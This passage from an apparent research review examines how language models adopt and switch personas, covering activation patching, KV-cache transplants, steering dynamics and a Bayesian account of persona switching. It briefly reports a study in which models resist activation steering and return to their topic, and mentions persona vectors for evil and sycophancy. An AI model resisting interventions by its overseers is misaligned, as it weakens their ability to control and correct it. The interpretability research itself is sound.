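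The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas that the model wouldn't normally adopt, such as a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, each answered yes or no in character. The in-character answer was "yes" for only half the statements, so a habit of agreeing would not produce the effect. The researchers fitted a formula to the model's behaviour at some steering strengths and used it to predict behaviour at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the new persona to overtake the old one, with a correlation of 0.97.

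The fits are impressive, but the formula has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to average behaviour. It also worked for a task that involved no character, in which the model had to learn new meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so behaviour can change as if the model were weighing evidence whether or not the hypothesis is about a person. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues can't yet explain why vectors computed from several examples steered less strongly than vectors of the same length computed from a single question. They also leave open how a network would carry out the updating.

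The account treats steering as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a persona, whatever the context contains, so it would count strongly against the account if the effects of steering and context were not additive. For example, steering towards the nurse persona might work well after a few nurse-like answers but do nothing after a few programmer-like ones, even though the model had room to change in both cases. Steering would then be doing something other than changing a prior.

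One of Jia and colleagues' results counts against this account. After its switch in Extraversion, the model had a higher error rate on the image-description benchmark than either persona, which a weighted average of the two personas' outputs could not produce. A third character in the mixture could explain the result, so the account is hard to refute unless researchers fix the list of characters in advance.

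### Movement in a shared persona space

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues tried to place every character on a map. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and jester, with five system prompts for each role. They averaged the residual stream over the responses to get a vector for each role, then calculated the main directions in which the vectors differed. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. On this map, the nurse and the programmer would be two points, and a persona switch would be a move from one to the other.

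The model's map of personas seems to form before post-training creates the default assistant. When researchers ran the same responses through a version of Gemma 2 27B without post-training, they found nearly identical directions. However, some of the similarity may come from the text itself, since it was the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, provide stronger support. They computed persona vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and found that system prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning could all raise or lower activity along these vectors. The vectors themselves also induced the traits. If three different ways of changing a character move the model along the same directions, those directions are a good candidate for a common mechanism. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) states the general hypothesis that persona vectors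 together form a persona space, and that a combination of activations along them specifies a model's overall disposition in a given conversation.

A map made from role-play responses, like a probe, can separate the roles even if the model doesn't use the map. Lu and colleagues' directions explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. A single coordinate can also miss important differences. "Angel" and "demon" prompts put one model at about the same distance from the default assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers.

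The most damaging result for this account would be a partial switch after a researcher had shifted the activations from the nurse's position to the programmer's along every direction in the space. If the model then apologised like the programmer but still sorted patients and recalled drug doses like the nurse, most of the character would have to be outside that space.

### Re-reading the persona cues

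In the simplest account, the model needs no lasting persona state, because its attention heads can read the cache entries for "emergency nurse" whenever it produces a token.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) observed something like this in three small models. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions after a system prompt that named a type of student, such as a good student or an Asian student. The prompts differed by one token. For each pair of students, Poonia and Jain chose questions that the model answered correctly as one student and incorrectly as the other. They then patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

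In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and from attention in layers 9 to 11. Patching the first MLP layer at only the identity word's position worked almost as well as patching it at every position, but the effect of that position faded quickly in later MLP layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use. When patching replaced a racial identity with a label such as "good" in the early layers, heads that had attended strongly to the identity word attended to it much less.

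This result is consistent with re-reading at a single token. It can't show whether attention returns to the identity word at the hundredth token, because the models only had to produce one letter. Patching the first layer at the only word that differs is nearly the same as changing the word. The persona effect was also tiny, with the probability of the correct answer averaging 0.27 percentage points lower for students with negative labels than for those with positive ones.

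Conversations provide some further support. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message predicted how assistant-like the next response would be, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. They conclude that a model's position depends more on that message than on its previous position, which we would not expect if personas had a lot of inertia.

A researcher could test the strict form of the account by letting the model read the system prompt and then blocking all later attention to the words "emergency nurse". If the reply still opened in the nurse's voice, positions after those words must hold the persona, which would refute the strict form. The opening matters most because the model can copy the voice of later words from the reply it has already written.

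### Routing to separate circuits

The nurse's reply and the programmer's reply could also come from partly different subnetworks in the model. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains a specialised subnetwork for each persona before anyone prompts or trains it to adopt one.

To find a subnetwork, the researchers ran a few hundred to a few thousand examples of a persona through the model. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the activation it acts on, kept the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. On questions about seeking power, Llama-2-13B matched the target persona 41% of the time with a prompt and 52% with a subnetwork. A version of the method that contrasts opposite personas reached 56.5%, and fine-tuning reached 64%. For characters from the television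 series *Friends*, the score rose from 18% with a prompt to 42% with a subnetwork.

The researchers chose and applied these subnetworks themselves. Their results show that removing some of a model's weights can make it express a persona better, but not that the intact model ever switches between subnetworks. The subnetworks for opposite personality types also differed in only about 0.8% to 1.3% of the weights. Those differences were larger in the MLPs than in attention, and Ye and colleagues conclude that personas depend mainly on feed-forward processing "rather than routing effects". They seem to use "routing" to mean only attention, rather than any mechanism that selects a persona, and they don't identify such a mechanism. The engagement loop that Marks and colleagues describe is also hypothetical, since nobody has yet found one in a real model.

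If a router exists, changing some small set of components should replace the whole character. The account would be much less convincing if researchers could change the nurse's vocabulary, medical knowledge and priorities one at a time, through unrelated components, and could find nothing that changed them together.

### Style imitation

A sceptic can accept that personas change a model's text and still deny that anything inside the model represents a character. Marks and colleagues mention, but don't endorse, the view that AI assistants are shallow systems that match inputs to patterns in their training data. Applied to personas, this view implies that the phrase "terse emergency nurse" only makes short sentences and clinical words more likely, and that the reader infers a nurse from the text.

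The best argument for this account is that it can explain much of the evidence for personas by itself. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier read 145,090 posts and comments by AI agents with assigned personas. For the 43 personas with enough text, it identified the right one 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. The paper treats this as confirmation that the agents expressed their personas, but a classifier can recognise a persona from its favourite words and topics. The triage results of Abdullahi and colleagues are open to a similar doubt.

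Experiments in which the answers can't vary in style are harder for the account to explain. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations with indirect cues about the user's race, gender or age, such as a question about playground games. The models then had to recommend five films, giving only titles and years. Cues that suggested a child or a Black user changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues that suggested a white user had no significant effect in any.

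Yan and colleagues used patching to find the layers responsible and measured how much the cues changed the activations there. The size of this change correlated with the size of the change in the recommendations, at up to 0.87. In some models, removing the cue's direction from the residual stream suppressed the effect, often more than instructing the model to ignore demographics did.

The content of a model's response can therefore depend on an internal signal about a person nobody has described. But that person is the user, and the model might treat the character it plays differently. Some of the effect could also come from a direct association between playground games and children's films, without any representation of a child.

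A decisive test would use questions that the nurse and the programmer would answer differently for reasons the prompt never mentions, and would limit each reply to one letter or number. If replacing an internal variable then changed the nurse's answers to the programmer's, imitation of manner could not fully explain the change.

### Which accounts conflict

These accounts partly answer different questions. *R$^2$A* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing personas to suit a task, gives a useful way to separate two of them. In simplified form, with $x$ for the task and context, $p$ for the persona instruction and $z$ for the persona that the model adopts,

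$$P(\text{reply} \mid x, p) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, p)\; P(\text{reply} \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is persona selection, and the second is persona realisation, which turns the selected persona into text. The equation describes behaviour, and a network need not have a separate module for each factor. The equation also doesn't specify where the model holds information about $z$ between tokens.

| Account | Where the model holds persona information | How one persona wins | What changes once it has won |
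|---|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | No claim | Evidence in the context combines with a prior | Credence in each character |
| Shared space | Position in the residual stream | No claim | Coordinates along shared directions |
| Re-reading | Cache entries for the persona cues | No claim | The information that attention brings to each token |
| Routing | Persona-specific circuits | A separate mechanism selects it | Which circuits are active |
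| Style imitation | No internal variable for a character | Cues make certain wording likely | Manner only |

The belief-updating and shared-space accounts are easy to combine. Bigelow and colleagues assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and derive from this that moving a given distance along a persona's direction adds a fixed amount to that persona's log-odds. The model's credence in a persona would then depend on where its activations lie along that direction. Yan and colleagues' results are consistent with this combination. When a conversation contained two types of cue, their effects on the activations largely added up, as movements in a space would, but the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each type produced separately. This could happen if behaviour responds less and less as the activations move further, but it could also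 happen because each list had room for only five films.

Re-reading is compatible with both of these accounts, because a model could recalculate a credence or a position from the same cues at every token. A router could also use belief updating, since the imagined engagement loop estimates a probability before it swaps personas.

Other combinations are impossible, at least when the accounts are taken strictly. Re-reading the persona words at every token is incompatible with a router that makes one lasting choice at the start of a reply. In the shared-space account, all personas use the same directions with different values, whereas under routing to separate circuits they use different components. Belief updating conflicts with a router that runs one persona at a time, because it lets two characters influence the same token when it is uncertain which one applies. Style imitation involves no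 internal variable that stands for a character, so it conflicts with belief updating about characters, the shared space and routing, which all require one. It is compatible with re-reading, because attention could collect only style from the persona words.

The accounts also lead to different expectations about the default assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gave a model personas such as a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare and asked which texts each would claim as its own. For these distinctive personas, comparing how surprising a text was to the persona and to the default assistant predicted the claims well. The prediction failed when the default assistant was replaced in this comparison by the persona that had actually written the text. The default assistant therefore seems to remain a reference point while the model plays another character. A strong prior or a central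 position in a shared space could explain this result, but it would be surprising if a router turned the assistant's circuits off completely.

The accounts thus disagree about five points of fact:

1. Whether the model carries a persona forward in later cache entries or reads the persona cues again at each token.
2. Whether one persona gives way to another gradually or all at once.
3. Whether different personas share directions and components or use separate circuits.
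4. Whether the default assistant still affects the output while another persona is speaking.
5. Whether a switch changes what the model represents as true and what it decides, or only its manner.

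## Whether the persona is carried forward or read again from the prompt

Persona information reaches each new token through the cache whether the model carries the persona forward or reads it again from the prompt. The two accounts differ only in which cache positions matter. When the model writes the hundredth word of the nurse's advice on fainting, its attention heads could draw on the entries at "terse emergency nurse", on a summary of the character stored later in the prompt, or on the 99 words of the reply so far. Under the strict re-reading account, only the entries at the persona words matter, while a model that carried the persona forward would use the later positions.

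If a user asks a model playing a nurse to become a programmer, everything the model stored about the nurse remains, because new tokens don't change old cache entries. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this formally. The switch must therefore come from new entries or from a change in how much attention each entry gets.

The two accounts overlap. By the middle layers, the entry at the word "nurse" already combines "terse" and "emergency" with whatever the model associates with nurses, so a head that attends to it retrieves a partly formed character rather than just a word. Observing that a model attends to the persona words therefore does little to show which account is right. The informative experiments change some positions and leave others alone.

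### Patching a single identity word

Poonia and Jain used 16 student identities that differed by only one word. The identities fell into four groups: racial (such as Asian and British), colour-based (such as White and Brown), positive (such as good and sharp) and negative (such as bad and dull). The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Every prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the next token was the answer letter.

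Poonia and Jain mainly tested Llama 3.2 1B, with further checks on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For each of ten pairs of students, they kept only the questions that the model got right as the first student and wrong as the second, which left between 71 and 300 questions per pair. They then measured how much each patch raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average for all four letters.

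Poonia and Jain propose a two-step process in which early MLPs (layers 1 to 3 in Llama 1B) enrich the identity word and middle attention layers (9 to 11) then read the result. Only MLPs near the end of the network affected the logits directly, so the early MLPs must have acted through later components, which supports this proposal. The 3B model gave similar results. Qwen also showed large effects in its 18th MLP layer and first attention layer, which they leave for future work.

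Five of the 12 influential attention heads examined in Llama 1B consistently attended more to the identity word when it was racial. This extra attention fell when a patch replaced the early MLPs' output at that word.

It is less clear that the process has much to do with personas. The probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.27 percentage points on average between negative and positive identities. The model was right as a good student and wrong as a bad one on 272 questions, and the reverse on 245. For "good" and "sharp", the corresponding counts were 71 and 72. Most of the selected questions were probably near-ties that any change of wording could tip either way. Patching on such questions traces how a one-word difference reaches the output, which may not be how a persona affects an answer.

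Selecting questions for disagreement could also inflate the measured effect. The second run gave the correct letter an unusually low score on these questions, so even an irrelevant disturbance might raise that score on average. Patching from a third identity, unrelated to either student, would show how much of the effect comes from the selection.

Patching the first MLP at the identity word has a large effect, as expected, because it comes close to swapping the word itself. The effect fades quickly in later MLPs, but this doesn't show that the information has moved elsewhere, because patching an MLP replaces only what that layer adds and leaves everything earlier layers wrote in the residual stream. Patching the entire residual stream at the identity word, one layer at a time, would show at which layer the rest of the network stops depending on that position.

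The results still favour re-reading for the first token of an answer, because the heads attend to the identity word and their attention depends on what the early layers wrote there. At that point, though, the model has not yet generated any reply text to draw on.

### The last position before the reply

Yan and colleagues, who studied how hints about a user change film recommendations, patched at the opposite end of the prompt, on its last token. Their conversations had five exchanges with one cue in each user turn, and a matched neutral version kept the same topics without the cues. They copied the last token's residual stream from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, just after attention. They scored each layer by how much closer the patch brought the neutral run's next-token probabilities to those of the cued run.

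They then used the best-scoring layers in the other experiments. Removing the direction associated with race in Qwen3-8B reduced the proportion of race-associated films by 0.128 in conversations with both race and age cues, while a random direction changed it by 0.001. That was at the highest strength, which reverses the component along the direction and makes it four times as large, rather than just deleting it. This is good evidence that the direction affects the recommendations, but weaker evidence that the direction is necessary.

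Patching the last position is not a good way to find out where the information is stored. Whatever the model uses for its first output token must reach that position by the final layer, so a late enough patch will work whichever account is correct. The copied activation also contains everything that attention has already gathered, which could have come directly from the words "playground games" or from a summary of the user several sentences later.

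Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the last prompt token also matters for the rest of the reply. Xu gave Gemma-2-2B eight personas, such as an engineer, a counsellor and a doctor, each described in several sentences, and asked each to review three kinds of plan. To isolate the persona's contribution to an activation, Xu subtracted the activation produced by a matching prompt with a neutral persona. Xu then removed this contribution at the last prompt token in layer 14 and let the model write 80 tokens.

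| Condition | Replies with at least one persona word |
|---|---|
| Unaltered persona prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Persona contribution removed at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona text in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Inserting the persona was just as ineffective. Xu copied the full layer-14 activation at the last token from the persona run into a prompt that asked for "a thoughtful person". The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. Over the next ten tokens, the divergence from the persona run fell only from 3.05 to 2.64. Inserting an estimate of the persona activation at nine layers lowered it only to 3.01.

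Xu concludes that persona content reaches later tokens through attention to the persona text. The experiment rules out one simple version of the carried-state account, in which the model stores the whole character in the last prompt token and relies on that afterward. But the whole task came after the persona description, and its cache entries were left unchanged, so a summary of the persona spread across those entries would have survived the edit.

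The measure may also favour re-reading. Xu chose the persona words from the descriptions, such as "reliability" for the engineer, so an attention head could copy them from the prompt without using any representation of an engineer. Layers after 14 could also read the persona from the prompt again at the position Xu had edited.

### Transplanting the cache between two characters

The most detailed experiment on the cache replaces a character's entries at every position at once. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and one pair of personas. Nurse Reyes is a dry, terse emergency nurse with 30 years' experience. Priya is an anxious, apologetic programmer three months out of a coding bootcamp. In every run, the user said a sourdough starter had died and asked why.

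The procedure was:

1. Run the model with Priya's system prompt and save the cache at each step of the reply.
2. Start a second run with the nurse's prompt and the same question.
3. After each step of the second run, overwrite its cache in the chosen layers with the one saved at the same step of Priya's run, then generate the next token.

Sun and colleagues tried 13 configurations and generated ten replies of up to 50 tokens for each. They counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". They also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, which falls when a reply repeats words. In two configurations they mixed the two caches instead of replacing one with the other. In another four they scrambled or shifted the positions in the nurse's cache and added nothing from Priya.

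| Change to the nurse's cache | Priya markers per 100 words | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers (1–8) replaced | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Middle layers (9–20) replaced | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Late layers (21–31) replaced | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All layers replaced | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| Layers 9–12 replaced | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Layers 13–16 replaced | 5.6 | 0.84 |
| Layers 17–20 replaced | 6.2 | 0.77 |
| Middle layers, 25% Priya | 0.6 | 0.85 |
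| Middle layers, 50% Priya | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| Positions shuffled | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Positions shifted by 1, 3 or 5 | 0.0–0.3 | 0.84–0.86 |

Replacing the middle layers was the only intervention that produced many Priya markers without much repetition. With all layers replaced, the model wrote phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". Many of the markers are signs of hesitant speech, which can also appear in broken text, so the counts alone don't establish a change of character.

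Overwriting layers 1 to 8 did not bring Priya's markers into the reply. The entries the model had already computed from the nurse's prompt remained in all the later layers, so the entries that matter for persona must be there. This broadly agrees with Poonia and Jain, who also found the important attention in and just beyond the middle of the network.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model's internal state moved towards Priya. Their score is the distance of the layer 28 residual stream from the nurse's average position minus its distance from Priya's, so a positive score means the state is closer to Priya. Replacing the middle layers gave +3.83, late layers +4.09, all layers +3.96 and early layers −1.38. By this measure, late replacement moved the state as far as middle replacement did, although it produced far more repetitive text. The study also reports that the cached values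 in the replaced layers closely resembled Priya's, which is expected because they were copied from hers.

A transplanted cache contains the entries for Priya's system prompt and for everything after it. The model should therefore write like Priya whether it re-reads the persona words at every token or uses a summary stored later in the prompt, so these results identify the layers that matter but not the positions.

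A follow-up with longer replies doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. In three replies of up to 150 tokens with the middle layers replaced, the marker rate was 16.7 per 100 words over the first 40 words and 11.9 over the whole reply. The corresponding rates in ordinary Priya replies were 17.5 and 11.7. The persona lasted, but the researchers put Priya's cache back after every token, so it could have lasted without the model carrying it forward.

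### What the shared-text control excludes

Priya's saved cache also holds the words Priya had already written, and the model may just continue in the style of recent text such as "um, I'm so sorry." To test this, Sun and colleagues ran the two prompts side by side on the same reply text. At each step they overwrote the nurse run's cache entries with those computed from the same tokens under Priya's prompt.

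| Layers replaced | Shift towards Priya, original | Shift towards Priya, shared text | Priya markers per 100 words, shared text | Lexical diversity, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | −1.38 | −1.09 | 0.0 | 0.82 |
| Middle (9–20) | +3.83 | +3.60 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| Late (21–31) | +4.09 | +2.42 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| All | +3.96 | +2.83 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

The shift in the middle layers barely changed, so Priya's earlier words can't be its only cause. About two fifths of the shift in the late layers disappeared, which suggests that imported text mattered more there. The model produced the shared text while the intervention was running, so that text wasn't neutral. Sun and colleagues therefore claim only that the shift is "not solely token history".

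The control doesn't exclude re-reading, because it makes only the reply text the same in both runs. The system prompts still differ, and the transplant includes their entries. The +3.60 could come entirely from heads that attend to Priya's description. It could also come from the entries at the shared words, which differ between the runs because they were computed after different prompts. Replacing the entries at the shared words while leaving the nurse's system prompt intact would distinguish these possibilities.

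The last row of the table is puzzling. A transformer's next output depends only on its cache and the newest token, so if the entire cache comes from Priya's prompt and the tokens are the same, the model should write ordinary Priya text. Ordinary Priya replies had 17.5 markers per 100 words over the first 40 words and a lexical diversity of 0.85, but the condition in the last row gave 3.3 and 0.57. The procedure must have disturbed something besides the persona, possibly the position numbering, since the two system prompts may differ in length. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

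### Why steering seems to reset at every token

Sun and colleagues turned to the cache because of another result, which they call reset dynamics. In an earlier experiment they steered one layer, either 24 or 28, towards Priya at every step. They measured the state at that layer before steering ($h^{\text{pre}}$) and after it ($h^{\text{post}}$), then compared the push with what happened by the next token:

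$$\Delta_{\text{forced}} = h_t^{\text{post}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{post}}, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{model}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{forced}} \rVert}$$

With strong steering, $R$ was between 0.98 and 1.00, and the second change pointed almost directly away from Priya. The model seemed to cancel each push with an equal and opposite one. Sun and colleagues describe this as a restoring force that keeps steering from building up into a lasting change of persona.

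However, nearly all of this follows from how a transformer works. The model computes $h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}}$ from the new token's embedding and from cached entries in the layers below, not from $h_t^{\text{post}}$. A change at layer 28 can't alter those entries, because the model computed them before it reached the change. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which studies how models pick numbers, describes the same pattern in another model, where an edit to the MLP in layer 29 could alter the cache only in layers 30 to 35. Steering at one token can therefore affect the next token's state at the steered layer only by changing which token the model chooses.

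Let $d_t = h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}$ be the difference between the unsteered states at two successive tokens. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = d_t - \Delta_{\text{forced}}$$

If the push is much larger than $d_t$, the right-hand side is close to $-\Delta_{\text{forced}}$. $R$ is then close to 1 and the direction is almost opposite to the push, even though the model has done nothing to counteract it.

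This explanation also predicts that $R$ should depart from 1 when the push is small, and it does. With a push of 4.0 units, $R$ was 1.64 and the directions were much less opposed. A typical difference of 5.2 units between tokens, at right angles to the push, would produce that value:

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{4.0^2 + 5.2^2}}{4.0} \approx 1.64$$

With the same 5.2 units and the strongest push at full context, 35.5 units, the formula gives 1.01, and Sun and colleagues measured 0.98. They also restricted the model's attention to the system prompt, which reduced the text to gibberish but left $R$ at 1.00. This restriction should have weakened any restoring force that relied on the conversation. The arithmetic gives the same $R$ if the unsteered state hardly changes from one step to the next.

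The reset therefore doesn't count for or against a carried persona. It would occur with any feature that a researcher steered strongly at a single layer. Steering can still work despite the reset, because a push that the researcher applies again at every token doesn't have to accumulate. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues added a fixed vector at layer 28 and got fluent text in the target's voice for three characters. Doubling the strength produced endless repetition. The pilot had only one reply per setting, and only the first 120 characters of each reply's text remain.

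Steering can also change the keys and values cached in the layers above it, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Few layers sit above layer 28 of 32, which is another reason not to extend the result to the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. In the number-picking study, the edit left the first digit of the answer unchanged but still influenced the continuation through the cache. Replacing only the cached values reproduced about 54% of the effect, while replacing only the keys reproduced about 14%.

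Other experiments deliberately use the same route, the key-value cache. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered the middle layers of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed a first exchange with a fixed response. The researchers then switched the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could detect the earlier injection, and only the cache could have carried that information forward. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) applies trained steering vectors only while the model reads the prompt, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cached keys and values once, before generation, to induce step-by-step reasoning. These methods show that a model can use a state planted in its cache, but not that it stores personas there by itself.

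Models sometimes resist steering in a stronger sense. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Switching off 26 internal features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so this recovery depends on specific parts of the model, whereas $R \approx 1$ can occur without any comparable mechanism.

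### Attention streams and the model's own replies

Philosophers have debated the related question of whether anything mind-like lasts from one token to the next. Jonathan Birch has argued that successive steps share only the transcript and the model's weights, and that this is too little to connect them psychologically. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin reply in *Where is the Mind?* that attention carries much richer information forward, through connections they call attention streams. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 of these streams (8 heads in each of 80 layers, with 100 earlier positions), and each carries 128 numbers.

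The count measures how much the architecture could transmit, but not how much the model uses. Beckmann and Butlin's better argument is an example from earlier work on Claude. The model had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model began the new line. They argue that attention carried this feature forward to guide the words that led up to "rabbit". They regard the feature as similar to an intention because it forms before an action, directs it and helps bring it about.

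Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights still determine everything in the cache. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same model can rebuild essentially the same cache by processing the transcript again. But the example concerns work that the model does at one position and uses at later ones, not hidden information. The word "rabbit" wasn't in the text yet, so the model could not simply have re-read it at the later positions. A persona could persist in the same way.

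Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe a similar arrangement for emotions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found activation directions for concepts such as "calm" and "desperate" that affect the model's preferences and behaviour. These directions reflect the emotion relevant to the current token and don't continuously track any one character. The model can still follow a character's emotional state by attending to earlier positions where the directions were active. Whether this counts as a carried state depends partly on the definition, because the emotion's representation isn't continuously active but the model doesn't have to infer the emotion again from the original words.

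Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on personas in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually leads the model to present itself as a conscious being, a persona they call Aura. In the first experiment, they kept the model close to the default assistant while it wrote its own turns, but didn't intervene while it processed the user's messages. At the user's tokens, the activations were almost the same as in a conversation without intervention, so the model doesn't seem to keep its own persona active while it reads. At those tokens, the direction that separates the assistant from other characters may describe the user.

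In the second experiment, they let the model process the full Aura conversation and then edited its cache. They moved the keys and values about 15% along the assistant direction in layers 32 to 47, but only at the tokens of the model's own earlier replies. The text of the conversation stayed the same. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a "language model" every time. On 12 further questions, a judge's average rating of how Aura-like the answers were fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

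Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence for a carried persona. The text of the conversation stayed the same, including the model's own Aura-like replies, but changing what was cached at those replies changed the identity the model gave for itself. The experiment used one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. Adding an assistant signal to the cache might override the Aura persona without removing the information that normally maintains it. If the model retrieves its persona from its own replies, the same edit at the user's tokens should have a much smaller effect.

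### Which account the evidence favours

Aura also differs from the nurse in that no instruction described Aura, so the model's earlier replies were the obvious place to find the character. The nurse's description stays at the top of the context throughout. Both accounts could be right, for different kinds of persona or at different points in the same conversation.

The evidence weakly suggests that a model reads an instructed persona again from the prompt at the start of a reply. Poonia and Jain found heads that attend to the identity word, and Xu found that the last prompt token holds little that the rest of the reply needs. However, neither experiment changed any summary of the persona that the model may have stored at other positions after the description. *The Assistant Axis* reports that a user's latest message largely predicts the character of the next response, which also suggests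 that models rely heavily on text they have just read. But the target model in those conversations had no system prompt, so this finding is little evidence of how long an instruction lasts.

Strict re-reading looks unlikely once a conversation is under way. Fraile Navarro's agent still spoke as Paul after its software had stopped sending the persona instruction, so the instruction isn't always necessary. But the agent could have picked up the voice from the earlier conversation, which was still in the context. The Aura experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the persona while leaving all the text in place.

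The cache transplants, Yan and colleagues' patching results, and the gradual loss of a persona in long conversations fit both accounts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues observed significant drift within eight rounds and hypothesized that the system prompt loses influence as it competes with more text for attention. This would explain the drift if the model re-reads the prompt. But a model that took its persona from its own replies would also drift, because each slightly more assistant-like reply would influence the next.

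Most plausibly, the model takes an instructed persona mainly from the prompt at first and relies more on its own replies as they accumulate. None of these experiments tests this shift directly. A direct test would have to edit the entries at the persona words and the entries at later positions separately, at several points in the same long reply.

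## Whether a switch is gradual or all-or-nothing

A context can contain evidence for more than one character. Suppose a chat model would normally reply as the default assistant, but the dialogue so far contains several answers in the nurse's clipped style. The model might shift a little further towards the nurse with each further such answer, or it might remain the assistant up to some point and then switch completely. The belief-updating account implies a gradual shift, and Bigelow and colleagues made it precise enough to compare with measurements.

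### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let $c$ be the target persona, $c'$ every alternative to it, and $x$ the context. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds $o$ of the persona once the model has read the context:

$$o = \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second measures how much better the persona predicts the context than the alternatives do. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the posterior log odds are the prior log odds plus the evidence. The sigmoid function $\sigma$, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, converts log odds back into a probability:

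$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{o}{1+o} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log o}} = \sigma(\log o)$$

Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the persona's answer with this same probability.

Each example in the context is a question followed by the persona's answer. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. However, earlier work had found that language models gain less from each further example, with the gain from the $n$th example shrinking roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$. Adding up these gains gives

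$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\, dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ is shorthand for $A/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

Because they also assume that a persona corresponds to a direction in activation space, steering with strength $m$ adds a fixed amount $a m$ to the log odds. With $b$ for the prior log odds before any steering, the full model is

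$$\log o = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

A fixed piece of extra evidence would add to the log odds in the same way as $a m$, so the formula can't show whether steering changes a prior or adds evidence.

### The crossover point

The persona and its alternatives are equally likely when the log odds are 0. Solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{-(a m + b)}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

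Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, $N^* = 6^2 = 36$ examples. A steering term $a m$ of +2 lowers this to $4^2 = 16$, and one of −2 raises it to $8^2 = 64$. Steering by the same amount therefore lowers $N^*$ by 20 examples in one direction and raises it by 28 in the other.

The table shows how the probability grows without steering.

| Nurse-like examples | Log odds | Probability of the nurse's answer |
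|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The log odds rise by the same amount from each row to the next, but the probability hardly moves at first. The first four examples raise the log odds as much as the twenty between 16 and 36, but they raise the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while the later twenty raise it by 38. This is because the sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is about 100 times greater at the crossover than at the start. A smooth change in log odds can therefore look like a sudden change in behaviour.

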